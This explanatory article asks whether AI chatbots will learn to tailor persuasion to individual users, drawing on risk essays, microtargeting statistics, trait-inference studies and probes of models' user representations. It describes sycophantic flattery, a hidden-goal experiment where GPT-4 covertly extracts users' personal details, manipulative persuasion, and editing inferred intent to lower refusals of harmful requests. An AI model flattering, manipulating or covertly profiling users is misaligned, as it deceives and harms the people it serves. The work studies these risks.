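# Whether AI systems that talk with many people will learn to tailor tone and content to each one

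## What the question asks

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best known today, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to predict which words come next. Developers then train the models further to be useful to users, a stage called post-training. Such a chatbot writes each reply from scratch, so it can explain a blood test differently to a frightened patient and to a nurse. *Tailoring*, which many researchers call personalisation, means changing the tone or content of a message to suit the person who receives it.

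Teachers, doctors, canvassers and con artists all tailored what they said long before computers. Advertisers and political campaigns now use computers for a coarser kind of tailoring called microtargeting, in which they write a handful of messages and use data such as age, party or personality to decide who gets which. A canvasser can answer the objection a voter actually raises, but she can visit only a limited number of homes. A chatbot could in principle respond to each person as she does, in as many conversations as its owner has computers to run.

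That number is already large. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion at the end of September. At a press briefing on 2 December, OpenAI said it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and that over 100 million people now pay, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). A table of OpenAI's past disclosures in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), starts at 100 million weekly users in November 2023, so the number grew twelvefold in under three years. These are the company's own counts, and a weekly user may be someone who asked only one question. The counts don't measure how long people spend talking to the system, which matters for some of the predictions below.

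### Two meanings of "many people at once"

Most of those conversations are private and run in parallel. The provider runs many copies of the same model, and each copy handles one conversation at a time or keeps several strictly separate. Two neighbours who ask about the same tax proposal might get answers with quite different emphases, and neither would know unless they compared answers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described ChatGPT as "very much like a single-player experience" in a 2025 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

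The other meaning is a group conversation, in which an AI system and two or more people all see the same messages. ChatGPT's group chats and the start-up Humans& aim at this. Tailoring works differently here because everyone reads what the system writes for any one participant. The system can fit a message to the mix of people present, but a compliment that pleases one colleague may annoy her rival. It also has to keep track of who said what and who knows what, and judge when to stay quiet. Skill in private conversations is therefore weak evidence of skill in groups.

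Some products make it hard to separate private conversations from group ones. OpenAI's "dots", introduced in September 2026, are agents that stay on and carry out tasks for a user without waiting for a request. Each will soon have its own email address, and OpenAI wants them later to take notes and answer the user's questions during meetings, Mediasat reported. If an agent wrote separately to five members of a committee, each conversation would be private, but the members would soon meet and compare what it had told them.

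### How a chatbot comes to know anything about a user

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. The model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. It computes each reply from the weights and from its context, which is the text that the surrounding software puts in front of it. Facts about a user have to get into that text somehow, and there are several ways in:

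- The current conversation. Users state facts about themselves, and they also give things away through vocabulary, spelling and the choice of question. Speech can carry more clues than typing. ChatGPT's voice features have 250 million weekly users, by OpenAI's count in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, though that includes people who only dictate.
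- Custom instructions. The user writes a standing note ("I'm a nurse, keep it short") and the software adds it to every conversation.
- Memory. The service stores facts from earlier conversations and feeds them back to the model in later ones.
- Data from the operator, meaning the business that builds a product on top of the model. A bank or a political campaign can insert what it already holds about a customer or voter, usually in text that the user never sees.
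- Connected accounts. Dots can link to more than 10,000 plug-ins and services, Gmail and Slack among them, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026).

Some notation helps separate two things that people call "learning". The model's reply *y* can be treated as a draw from a probability distribution *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *q*, *u*), where *q* is the question, *u* is everything in the context that bears on who the user is, and θ is the model's weights. The model tailors its replies if their distribution changes with *u* while *q* stays the same. A generic message, the same for everyone, is written with *u* left blank.

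Memory changes *u* for one user, and the model no longer has the memory if that user deletes it. Further training changes θ, which affects the replies that everyone using the new version gets, including new users. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises assistants that "learn what matters to you". RTTNews describes this as carrying over context from earlier conversations, which changes *u*.

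The two can work together. Suppose a developer trains a model on the reactions of millions of users. The weights may come to encode a general pattern, such as that people who write in a certain anxious style respond well to reassurance. A new user's first three sentences then supply enough of *u* for the model to apply that pattern. The model treats her in a way it learned from others and has no memory of her, so switching memory off would make no difference.

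### Who predicted it

Two essays from before ChatGPT's release describe the worry at length. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, Daniel Kokotajlo described several tools that he expected to improve. One was a chatbot with millions of daily users, which its owner first optimises to keep people engaged and later retrains to promote some view. Another was a "coach" that reads a person's conversation history with a target and advises them on what to say next.

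Kokotajlo's main argument was that many persuasive strategies only work once they have been adjusted to the particular target, and that no human persuader gets enough attempts to do this. An AI system with access to "millions of conversations with similar targets" would. In his made-up example, a system might find that a certain challenge flusters 90% of people in some demographic. If it responded with a kind word and a change of subject, half of them would be open to a related argument the following week, compared with 10% otherwise. Such a system would also learn constantly and from the whole population, whereas older propagandists had to wait for slow and noisy signs of success. In the notation above, his persuader stores what it learns from millions of conversations in θ and uses *u* to choose among those lessons.

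He did not expect this to cause a catastrophe. He thought that progress would probably be gradual and that defences would improve as well. He gave a 5% chance that the problem would matter more than AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend).

Beth Barnes, in *Risks from AI persuasion*, began with the poor record of existing persuasion methods. The propaganda studies she looked at found effects of perhaps one or two percentage points of vote share, and only about 5% of Americans switched party leaning between 2011 and 2017. She also thought that evolution should have made people fairly hard for strangers to manipulate in a short exchange. She worried more about influence over many hours, because friends and partners probably shape a person's views far more than advertisements do, and persuasion has always been limited by how many people are available to spend that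 time.

So she described AI systems that could. One is a companion with a persona tailored to one person, who talks to it as much as he likes. After some months, there is an even chance that he has formed an emotional bond with it and that it sways his opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. Somebody else controls which opinions it conveys. Another is an assistant so reliable on matters a person can check that he also trusts it on matters he can't, and lets it filter his news. She gave each a 30% chance of becoming technically possible early enough to matter, meaning at least a year before AI systems capable of long-range strategic planning. This assumed about $100 million of dedicated effort. She gave a 15% chance to a stronger system, which half of people would come to trust above all other sources even after a warning that it might be lying. She called these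 "very made-up numbers".

Barnes also estimated that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would buy training data from 30 million ten-minute chats with people who then report their opinions. OpenAI now reaches forty times that many people in a week without paying them, but ordinary use doesn't include the second part of her design, in which people report what they believe afterwards. Barnes doubted how useful these reports would be, since what people say straight after a conversation may not last or affect what they do.

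Altman's much shorter and much better-known contribution is an October 2023 post. He wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might have strange results. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, and Lee (2023) reported it for Fox News the following week in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. Altman doesn't define "superhuman" or argue for his prediction. He doesn't mention tailoring either, and a system could out-persuade any human without it, by writing one excellent argument and sending it to everybody.

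Altman returned to the subject in 2025, in Conversations with Tyler, and described a scenario that requires no tailoring. With "the whole world talking to this one model", he said, and the model learning from the world as it goes, it might subtly convince people of something without anyone intending it. This worry is about θ, since the same slant would spread across every conversation. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, was less concerned and replied that, as a professor, he finds people "pretty hard to persuade". Altman said he hoped Cowen was right, but neither had much evidence.

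### Whose purpose it serves, and by what means

Much tailoring is good for the person who receives it. If someone asks what an index fund is and the phrasing suggests a beginner, a short answer without jargon is better. But a broker's chatbot could draw the same inference and use it to recommend a fund with high fees, on the grounds that a beginner won't notice them. Both cases involve the same information and skill. A rough test is whether the user would still be content after seeing what the system had inferred and how it had used it.

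Whether the user *likes* the reply is a worse test. Sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, can please users and keep them coming back while leaving them misinformed. Barnes expected something close to this to happen by default. In the scenario she considered most likely, assistants get their best feedback when they argue compellingly for what the user already thinks and present weak versions of the other side, so they learn to do this more.

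Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fair or unfair. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect, though legal definitions differ. If a smoker mentions his small daughter and a chatbot therefore gives him accurate facts about second-hand smoke, it is tailoring its message and persuading him, but not manipulating him. If it invents a statistic, or waits for the hour when he is loneliest, it is manipulating him, even though it still aims to get him to stop smoking.

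People often confuse the aim of influencing someone with the method. The University of Birmingham page quotes a passage that says manipulation "can be good if it's used for good", and then cites Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind, whose example is "persuading" people to eat better. Persuading people to eat better doesn't require trickery. Deceiving someone for a good cause is still deception, and a salesman with a selfish motive may give a customer sound reasons.

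The hard cases involve true statements. Kokotajlo suspected that selective reporting does more damage than outright fake news, and a private conversation suits selective reporting well. The user may be able to check each fact in a reply but cannot see what the system left out or what it told other users. A related difficulty arises in training. Barnes treated the gap between training a system to persuade and training it to explain correctly as a special case of the alignment problem. A rater can easily report that an explanation convinced her, but it is much harder to judge whether it should have, particularly on a subject she had to ask about.

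### Four claims that can fail separately

The prediction that AI systems will tailor what they say to each person, and gain influence by it, contains at least four claims:

- The system can read a person. From the text in its context it can work out what someone knows, believes, wants or feels, including where those beliefs differ from the facts (an ability that psychologists call theory of mind).
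- It adapts unprompted. Its replies change to suit that person when nobody has instructed it to tailor them.
- Adapting increases its influence. A tailored message changes beliefs or behaviour more than a generic one does.
- It can do all this in a group, where the people it is adapting to can see one another's messages.

Evidence for one of these claims is often mistaken for evidence for another. A model might correctly guess users' politics on a test but still give everyone the same answer about taxes. It might adopt a warmer tone with some users without becoming more persuasive to them. A campaign could order tailored messages from a model that would never produce them unprompted, so the claim about influence can be true even if the one about unprompted adaptation is false.

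How much influence tailoring appears to have depends heavily on what the tailored message is compared with. Researchers commonly measure persuasion in percentage points, as the average difference in agreement, on a 0–100 scale, between people who were given a persuasive message and people who were not. In an invented example, people given no persuasive message average 50, readers of a generic message average 58, and readers of a tailored one average 59. The tailored message has an effect of 9 points, but tailoring accounts for only 1 of them. An experiment without the generic message cannot separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of receiving a persuasive message at all.

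The word "learn" in the question refers to unprompted adaptation. Testing today's models can show whether they already tailor their replies, but whether future models do so will depend on what post-training rewards. If users tend to approve of replies that fit them, later models may learn to tailor even if current ones treat everyone alike.

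## How much tailoring could add, in theory

A persuader who knows nothing about her audience can still try out several messages and send the best one to everybody. Tailoring adds influence only if it beats that. The gain from tailoring is therefore the average effect when each person receives the message that works best on him, minus the average effect of the best single message. If *e*(*i*, *m*) is the effect of message *m* on person *i*, in percentage points, then

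gain = mean over *i* of [ max over *m* of *e*(*i*, *m*) ] − max over *m* of [ mean over *i* of *e*(*i*, *m*) ]

The gain from tailoring can't be negative, because a persuader who knows everyone's best message can still send them all the same one. But it can easily be zero, because tailoring only helps if the best message differs from person to person. Suppose one advertisement moves young people by 10 points and old people by 2, while another moves them by 8 and 1. The age groups respond very differently, but the first ad is better for both, so a campaign should send it to everyone.

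Let *D* be the difference between two messages' effects on a given person. With only these two messages, the formula for the gain simplifies to half of (the average size of *D*, ignoring its sign, minus the size of the average *D*). If *D* has the same sign for everybody, those two quantities are equal and the gain is zero.

### A worked example

Take a population with two equally common types of people and three possible messages. The effects, in percentage points, are:

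| Message | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| C (generic) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

A system that always identifies each person's type correctly sends A to type 1 and B to type 2, and moves everybody by 6 points. That is 0.5 points better than sending C to everyone. If nobody had thought of C, the best single message would have averaged 5 points, and the same tailoring would have gained a full point. Comparing tailoring with a weak generic message therefore overstates the benefit of tailoring. Strong generic messages do exist in practice. *Nano-targeting or mass appeal?* (LSE Impact Blog, 2025) describes a representative UK survey experiment on climate policy and concludes that campaigns can shift attitudes with broad appeals to the majority.

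Real systems sometimes misidentify a person's type. If the system is right with probability *p*, the average effect of tailoring is 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 2*p*. At 70% accuracy the average is 5.4, slightly worse than C, and tailoring breaks even with C at 75%.

A system can do better than this if it can identify which of its predictions are unreliable. If it is 90% sure about half the population and can only guess about the other half, its overall accuracy is still 70%. It can tailor for the first half, which yields 5.8 points, and send C to the rest, which yields 5.5. The average is 5.65, slightly above the generic message. So overall accuracy doesn't determine whether tailoring helps, and a good fallback message is useful even to a persuader who tailors.

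If one person of each type is in a group conversation, both read the same reply. A and B each average 5 points and C averages 5.5, so C is best. Knowing both people perfectly makes no difference, because the system can't send them different messages. If the two were the same type, it could use A or B and get 6 again.

A chatbot can also write far more than three messages. Suppose every version of an argument has the same average effect, but its effect on each person differs from that average by a random amount, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 1 point. If these differences are independent and follow a bell curve, giving each person the best of 2 versions gains about 0.6 points. The best of 10 gains 1.5, and the best of 100 gains 2.5. These estimates are optimistic because versions of one argument will probably succeed and fail with the same people. The system also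 has to identify which version works best for each person.

### What it takes to learn who responds to what

One way to find out is by experiment. A researcher gives two messages to two random groups and compares their average opinions afterwards. Opinions on a 0–100 scale vary a lot whatever people have read, and a standard deviation of 25 points is a reasonable assumption. The number of people required for each message is then

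*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / *d*²

where *d* is the true difference between the messages. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance (the "power" of the test) of detecting a difference that exists. For a difference of 1 point, *n* is about 9,800, or 19,600 people in total.

That only establishes which message is better on average. To tailor messages, the researcher must find out whether the gap between them differs between two kinds of people. If the population splits into two equal groups, each group's estimate rests on half the people, which doubles its variance (the square of the standard deviation). Subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. Detecting a 1-point difference between the groups' gaps therefore takes four times as many people, about 78,500 in total.

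Large variations are much easier to detect. In the worked example, A beats B by 2 points in one type and loses by 2 in the other, so the variation is 4 points, and detecting it would take about 4,900 people. Detecting a variation of half a point would take about 314,000. If the unusual type makes up only one person in twenty, even a 1-point variation would take about 413,000.

American campaigns work on a smaller scale. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 advertising experiments that 51 campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020. These covered 617 ads and over 500,000 respondents, or roughly 800 people per ad before setting aside a control group. Under the assumptions above, that is enough to detect a difference of about 3.5 points between two ads. The targeting algorithms in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, a study of ads attacking Joe Biden,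 learned from 1,500 people and five ads.

Detecting a 1-point variation takes 78,500 people, and ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 15,000 times as many. This gives a statistical basis to Kokotajlo's argument, in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, about learning from millions of conversations. Only a system that has very many conversations can learn fine distinctions between people by trial and error.

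An AI system can also learn them without trial and error. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about how people differ, and may correctly predict that a farmer and a student will want different arguments about fuel tax. Researchers can also reduce the sample they need by asking for people's opinions beforehand. If the earlier answers account for half of the variance in the later ones, the required sample halves.

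### Advertisements matched to personality

The best-known field evidence on tailored messages predates chatbots. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, ran three advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected them by their Likes (the pages and interests they had endorsed). Liking "Stargate", for instance, was associated with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion.

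In the first campaign, a British beauty retailer showed women ads written for introverts or for extraverts. The ads matched some women's presumed personality but not others'. The campaign reached 3.1 million users and led to 390 purchases. Women who saw matching ads were 1.54 times as likely to buy as those who saw mismatched ads, but no more likely to click.

That ratio compares the right ad with the wrong one. The gain from tailoring requires a comparison with the best single ad, and the published counts make it possible to work this out. Purchases per 100,000 women reached were:

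| Audience | Ads for introverts | Ads for extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts | 11.4 | 14.4 |
| Average, weighting audiences equally | 13.6 | 11.3 |

Matched ads averaged 15.1 purchases, 55% more than mismatched ads but only 11% more than the retailer would have got by showing everyone the ads for introverts. All of that 11% comes from the extraverts. Among them, the matching ads produced 117 purchases and the ads for introverts produced 90, from audiences of similar size. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, by a simple test on these counts.

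The second campaign, for a crossword app, advertised to people high or low in openness to experience, a trait that covers curiosity and liking for novelty. People who saw a matching ad were 1.31 times as likely to install the app. But the ad for people low in openness did at least as well as the other ad in both audiences. Among less open people, 0.96% of those who saw it installed the app, compared with 0.41% for the other ad. Among more open people, the rates were 0.54% and 0.48%, a difference within chance. If everybody had seen the ad for people low in openness, 0.75% would have installed the app, compared with 0.72% under matching. So Matz and colleagues found a statistically clear matching effect in a case where the formula gives a gain of zero.

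The third campaign advertised a puzzle game to an audience that was introverted on average. A gentle text about unwinding after a hard day led 0.37% of people to install the game, against 0.32% for the company's usual, more excitable text. This campaign compared the tailored text with a generic one, but the gentle text might have worked better on anyone. Matz and colleagues reported additional evidence that general appeal didn't fully explain the difference.

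In *Psychological targeting*, Sharp, Danenberg and Bellman (2018) objected that two of the three studies never compared targeted ads with untargeted ones. The calculation above supports them on the size of the benefit. They later disclosed in a *Correction for Sharp et al., Psychological targeting* (2018) that their institute receives money from Facebook and its competitors.

### How ad delivery can imitate a matching effect

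In *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) doubted that the campaigns could show cause and effect. Matz and colleagues chose the audiences, but Facebook's software selected which members of each audience would see which ad, so users weren't assigned to ads at random.

Whenever a user is about to see an ad, the platform's software chooses one through an auction, based on what each advertiser will pay and a prediction of how likely this user is to respond. Two ads with the same target audience can therefore reach different people within it, which Braun and Schwartz (2021) and others call divergent delivery.

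A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 4% of keen shoppers and 1% of everyone else will buy a product whichever ad they see. If keen shoppers make up half of the first ad's viewers and a fifth of the second's, 2.5% of the first ad's viewers and 1.6% of the second's will buy. The first ad will look over 50% more effective, even though neither ad had any effect.

In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that delivery algorithms can threaten field studies in general, but thought the algorithms were unlikely to explain this pattern of results. Their view has some merit, because if the software found more buyers for one of the ads, that ad would do better in both audiences. To imitate a matching effect, the software would have to favour the introvert ads among introverts and the extravert ads among extraverts. But a system that predicts individual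 responses might do that, and the published totals can't rule it out.

*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) later examined this worry using data from Meta, Facebook's parent company. It covers 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared ads on Meta's services. These tests randomise which ad a user is *eligible* to see, but the auction still decides who sees it. The researchers compared the resulting audiences on 86 characteristics, including age, sex and the numerical profile that Meta uses to rank ads. In 22% of comparisons the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. In 3,204 tests that compared people eligible for an ad with a no-ad control group, only 0.16% did.

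Four of the five researchers work for Meta, one of them part-time, and the fifth, Brett Gordon, co-wrote the 2018 letter. They regard divergent delivery as intentional, since an advertiser wants to know how an ad will perform with the software's help. It is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether the *words* made the difference. Using identical settings and fixed placement for both ads seemed to remove the imbalance, but only three of the 181,890 tests met all of the researchers' conditions.

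### Why political scientists found less

Political scientists have generally been more sceptical of targeting than psychologists. Harukawa (2021) contrasts psychological research, which finds that messages work better when matched to the recipient, with a large panel study of US presidential campaign ads. It found small average effects and little variation between people. If each ad has about the same effect on everyone, the ranking of ads hardly changes from person to person, and tailoring can add almost nothing.

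Some of the disagreement comes from what matched messages are compared with. In the worked example, matched messages have an effect of 6 points and mismatched ones an effect of 4, so a psychologist could correctly report that matching makes a message 50% more effective. But a campaign manager who already had message C would gain 9% by switching to matched messages.

The researchers also measure different things. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, compared how persuasive people found political ads that did or didn't fit their personality. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* used a similar five-point rating and estimated that showing 100,000 people ads in a style that fits them would persuade 2,490 more of them. But "persuaded" here means rating the ad above the midpoint of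 the scale. Someone can find an ad persuasive because they already agree with it, so these results are weak evidence that tailoring changes minds.

Political scientists often look at votes, which are much harder to move. Haenschen (2022) randomly assigned 871,479 voters to microtargeted Facebook ads or a control group and found no detectable overall effect on turnout. Ads about abortion rights raised turnout by 1.66 percentage points in competitive districts, mainly among women, while ads about healthcare, immigration and gun control had no effect. One positive result among several messages and subgroups could be due to chance. Aggarwal et al. (2023) ran an experiment with 2 million voters and found no average effect on turnout. The ads seemed to raise turnout by 0.4 points among people leaning towards Biden and lower it by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump. If those figures are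 right, the two groups responded differently, but detecting the difference took a sample of millions.

Experiments of ordinary size could easily miss such differences, so their failure to find any is weaker evidence against them than it looks. In *Persuasive Political Targeting*, Druckman (2023) wrote that there was surprisingly little research on whether targeting persuades people.

The experiment that comes closest to measuring the formula avoids several of these problems. In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues randomly assigned people within a survey, measured their support for a policy, and compared targeted ads with the best single ad. According to MIT News, in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, more than 23,000 people first saw either basic information or one of many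 video ads about an immigration bill or universal basic income. The researchers used the responses to train a machine-learning model to predict which ad would work best on whom. They then showed over 5,000 new people the basic information, a random ad, the ad that had performed best overall, or the ad the model picked for them.

Targeting by a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than the best single ad. That is much larger than the 9% in the worked example, but it is a relative gain. If the best ad moved opinion by 3 points, targeting would add 2.1 points. The benefit varied substantially between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign.

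Using up to four characteristics added nothing. Party or some other broad trait may capture most of what matters, or finer differences may exist that the experiment was too small to find. The model learned from 23,000 people, spread over two policies and many ads, whereas detecting a 1-point variation between just two ads takes about 78,500. Even if the researchers had split all 5,000 later participants between two targeting methods, they could have reliably detected only a difference of at least about 2 points, unless they adjusted for earlier opinions.

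A chatbot provider has enough users to look for finer differences, but it also needs to know how each conversation affected the user's opinion. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that a platform selling products can see whether a person bought one and keep improving its targeting, while reliable information about voters' attitudes and choices is much harder to get. Similarly, a chatbot provider may soon find out whether a user bought the running shoes its chatbot recommended, but it usually won't find out how a user voted after the chatbot argued for a tax cut.

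## Whether models can read a person and adapt to them

A system has to recognise what kind of person it is talking to, even if it already knows which message works best on each kind. In the worked example above, tailoring beat a good generic message only when the system identified people's types correctly more than 75% of the time. Language models can reach that accuracy for some traits if they have enough revealing text, but they fall far short of it for others.

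### Guessing traits from ordinary text

People reveal more about themselves than they notice. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) includes a short text whose writer complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout and a mall that was crowded before Maghrib (the sunset prayer), and remembers watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. The text never names a city or an age, but the Industrial Area is a district of Doha, and someone who was at school in 2010 is probably between 28 and 33 now.

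*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) measured how well models infer personal traits from what people write. The researchers read 5,814 Reddit comments from 520 profiles and recorded what they could infer about eight traits: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They then asked nine models to do the same. GPT-4 did best, matching the researchers' answer 85.5% of the time with its first guess and 95.2% of the time within three. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%). It cost about a hundredth as much as human readers.

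The researchers made the answer key by reading the comments themselves, so these scores measure agreement with careful human readers, who could also use a search engine and see which forum each comment came from. They left out every trait they weren't fairly sure about, and the key contains 1,066 of the 4,160 possible answers (eight traits for 520 people), or about a quarter. GPT-4 was therefore right 85.5% of the time when the text revealed enough for a human to tell, and the researchers had picked forums where people were likely to reveal such things.

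Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, had a better way to check guesses about two of the traits, age and sex. Their test covered 208 Reddit users who had stated both in labels on their profiles, and they removed comments that disclosed either one directly. When they gave GPT-4o a user's whole history, as Staab and colleagues had done with GPT-4, it was right 92.1% of the time. An age range counted as right if it contained the person's age.

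Khan and colleagues' own method was less accurate, at 84.6%, but it traced each guess back to particular comments. These were typically only about 3% of the user's history, or about a dozen of the average user's 450 comments. GPT-4o could infer the trait from those comments alone 51.9% of the time. With the same number of random comments, it was right only 7.5% of the time, presumably because it usually declined to guess. A chatbot may therefore be able to infer very little about someone from a few ordinary messages, but a lot if it has a long memory.

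GPT-4o came out in 2024, and newer models are probably better at this. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), which tested GPT-5.6 Sol among others, reports that the newest models can identify a text's author, human or AI, from a single sample. Recognising an author differs from guessing someone's age, but both depend on picking up small clues in the writing.

Personality seems much harder to infer. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) compared models' guesses with people's scores on a ten-item questionnaire. The correlation between the two would be 0 if the guesses were useless and 1 if they were perfect. The best model reached 0.05 for "is reserved" and 0.17 for "tends to find fault with others". If scores follow a bell curve, a model with a correlation of 0.17 would place a person on the correct side of the average about 55% of the time. At that accuracy,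 and with the numbers in the worked example, matching messages to personality would work less well than sending everyone a good generic message.

Reddit comments also differ from what people type to a chatbot. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that people write shorter, blunter messages to AI assistants than to human agents. The messages to humans scored 14.5% higher on politeness and 5.3% higher on grammar. A message like "fix this formula" reveals little about the person who wrote it. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) offers a more realistic test. Real users rarely state their preferences, so the model must infer a simulated user's preferences from many past chats about other things.

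A chatbot can also learn about a user by asking questions. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a public task, to be good company, and a hidden one, to find out the user's age, sex and where they lived. Other copies of GPT-4 played the users, under instructions not to reveal these details. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed right 59.2% of the time. The researchers thought it unethical to try this on real people, who might be more guarded than GPT-4 or much less so.

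### Looking for the user inside the model

A model that can state a user's age when asked might not use it otherwise. To find out, researchers examine the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a trait from these numbers. If *h* is the hidden state, the probe computes a score *w* · *h* + *b* for each category, such as "child" or "adult", and picks the category with the highest score. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probe usually picks the right one.

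*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used such probes in TalkTuner, a prototype that shows users what a chatbot has inferred about them. The researchers had language models play users of a given age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and probed Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. The probes identified these traits correctly 94–98% of the time, which looks like strong evidence that the model represents its user.

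Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on the same conversations without using any language model. It only counted words and short sequences of letters, but it did about as well:

| Trait | Chance | Word and letter counts | Probe of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% |

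The probes' high scores therefore don't show that Llama had inferred anything about the user. When Garg trained the classifier on users played by GPT-3.5 and tested it on users played by Llama, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so it had partly learned GPT-3.5's writing style rather than clues about the trait. Llama may still represent its users, as Garg points out, but conversations written to make a trait obvious can't show whether it does.

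Better evidence comes from altering the representation and checking whether the model behaves differently. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, did this with three open models that have 7 to 8 billion weights each:

1. They gave the model a conversation, often a real one between a person and ChatGPT, and asked it multiple-choice questions about the user. The questions covered 13 traits, including gender, income, mood and whether the user meant harm.
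2. They trained a matrix *A* to compress the model's hidden state into a short summary of the user, *v* = *A h*, which has only 128 numbers.
3. They trained a second matrix *B* to add this summary to the hidden state of another copy of the model, which had never seen the conversation. They adjusted both matrices until the copy answered the questions as the original had.
4. They edited *v*, for instance by moving it from the average for "male" users towards the average for "female" users, and checked what changed.

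In Llama-3.1-8B, the edits flipped the multiple-choice answer about the chosen trait 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random changes of the same size. They also flipped answers about other traits 37% of the time, so they weren't very precise. Changing what the model inferred about a user also changed how it treated them. In one example, lowering the user's inferred income led the model to recommend cheaper travel. Changing the inferred intent from adversarial to benign cut Llama's refusal rate on the same harmful requests from 98% to 62%.

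Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on artificial cues work badly on real conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.99 on other artificial cues but 0.43 on natural chats with Llama, where probes trained on natural chats scored 0.70. Even a probe that works well may not locate the part of the hidden state that drives behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that, for truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for detecting a concept differed from the best one for changing it in 59 of 60 comparisons.

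Holmov and colleagues' experiment used the model's own answers as the answer key, so a high score doesn't mean that the model was right about anyone. When they had little information about the user, all three models defaulted to a male, European, middle-income person with no interest in politics. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, identified a man as a woman when he talked about designing clothes. For some groups, such stereotyped guesses persisted even when users had said at the start which group they belonged to.

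### Newer models and famous users

Outside researchers can't edit the hidden states of the leading commercial models, but they can change who the user appears to be. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues did this in *user awareness in frontier models*, using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which puts the user's email address into the model's context. They invented accounts for 280 people: 70 well-known AI figures, 70 unknown people at the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. Each "user" then gave Claude the same tasks, which were unrelated to the user's identity.

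Claude treated the well-known AI figures slightly differently from ordinary users. For example, it was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said in an ethical dilemma. The difference was larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, its confidence was 5 points lower, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests with suspicion. With Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising AI, it was 14 points more likely to treat such requests with suspicion.

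Nobody had asked Claude to adapt, and it seems unlikely that Anthropic trained it to treat these people differently. Of 24 models from several companies tested with Askell's identity, 22 reported lower confidence than they did with ordinary users, 16 of them by a statistically significant margin. In most newer models, the user's identity rarely appears in the reasoning written out before an answer. It appeared in 64% of cases for GLM-4.6, but in fewer than 2% for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.5 Flash is a recent exception, at 63%.

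This is good evidence that current models adapt unprompted to some users. It is weaker evidence that they adapt to everyone else, because a model can learn about Askell from its training data but can infer very little from most people's names.

### Working out what someone believes

Age and income rarely change during a conversation, but what a person knows or believes can change with each message. The classic test of whether someone can track another person's beliefs is the false-belief task. In one version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The person being tested is asked where Sally will look when she comes back. To answer "in the basket", they have to separate what Sally believes from where the marble is. Children begin to answer correctly at about age four.

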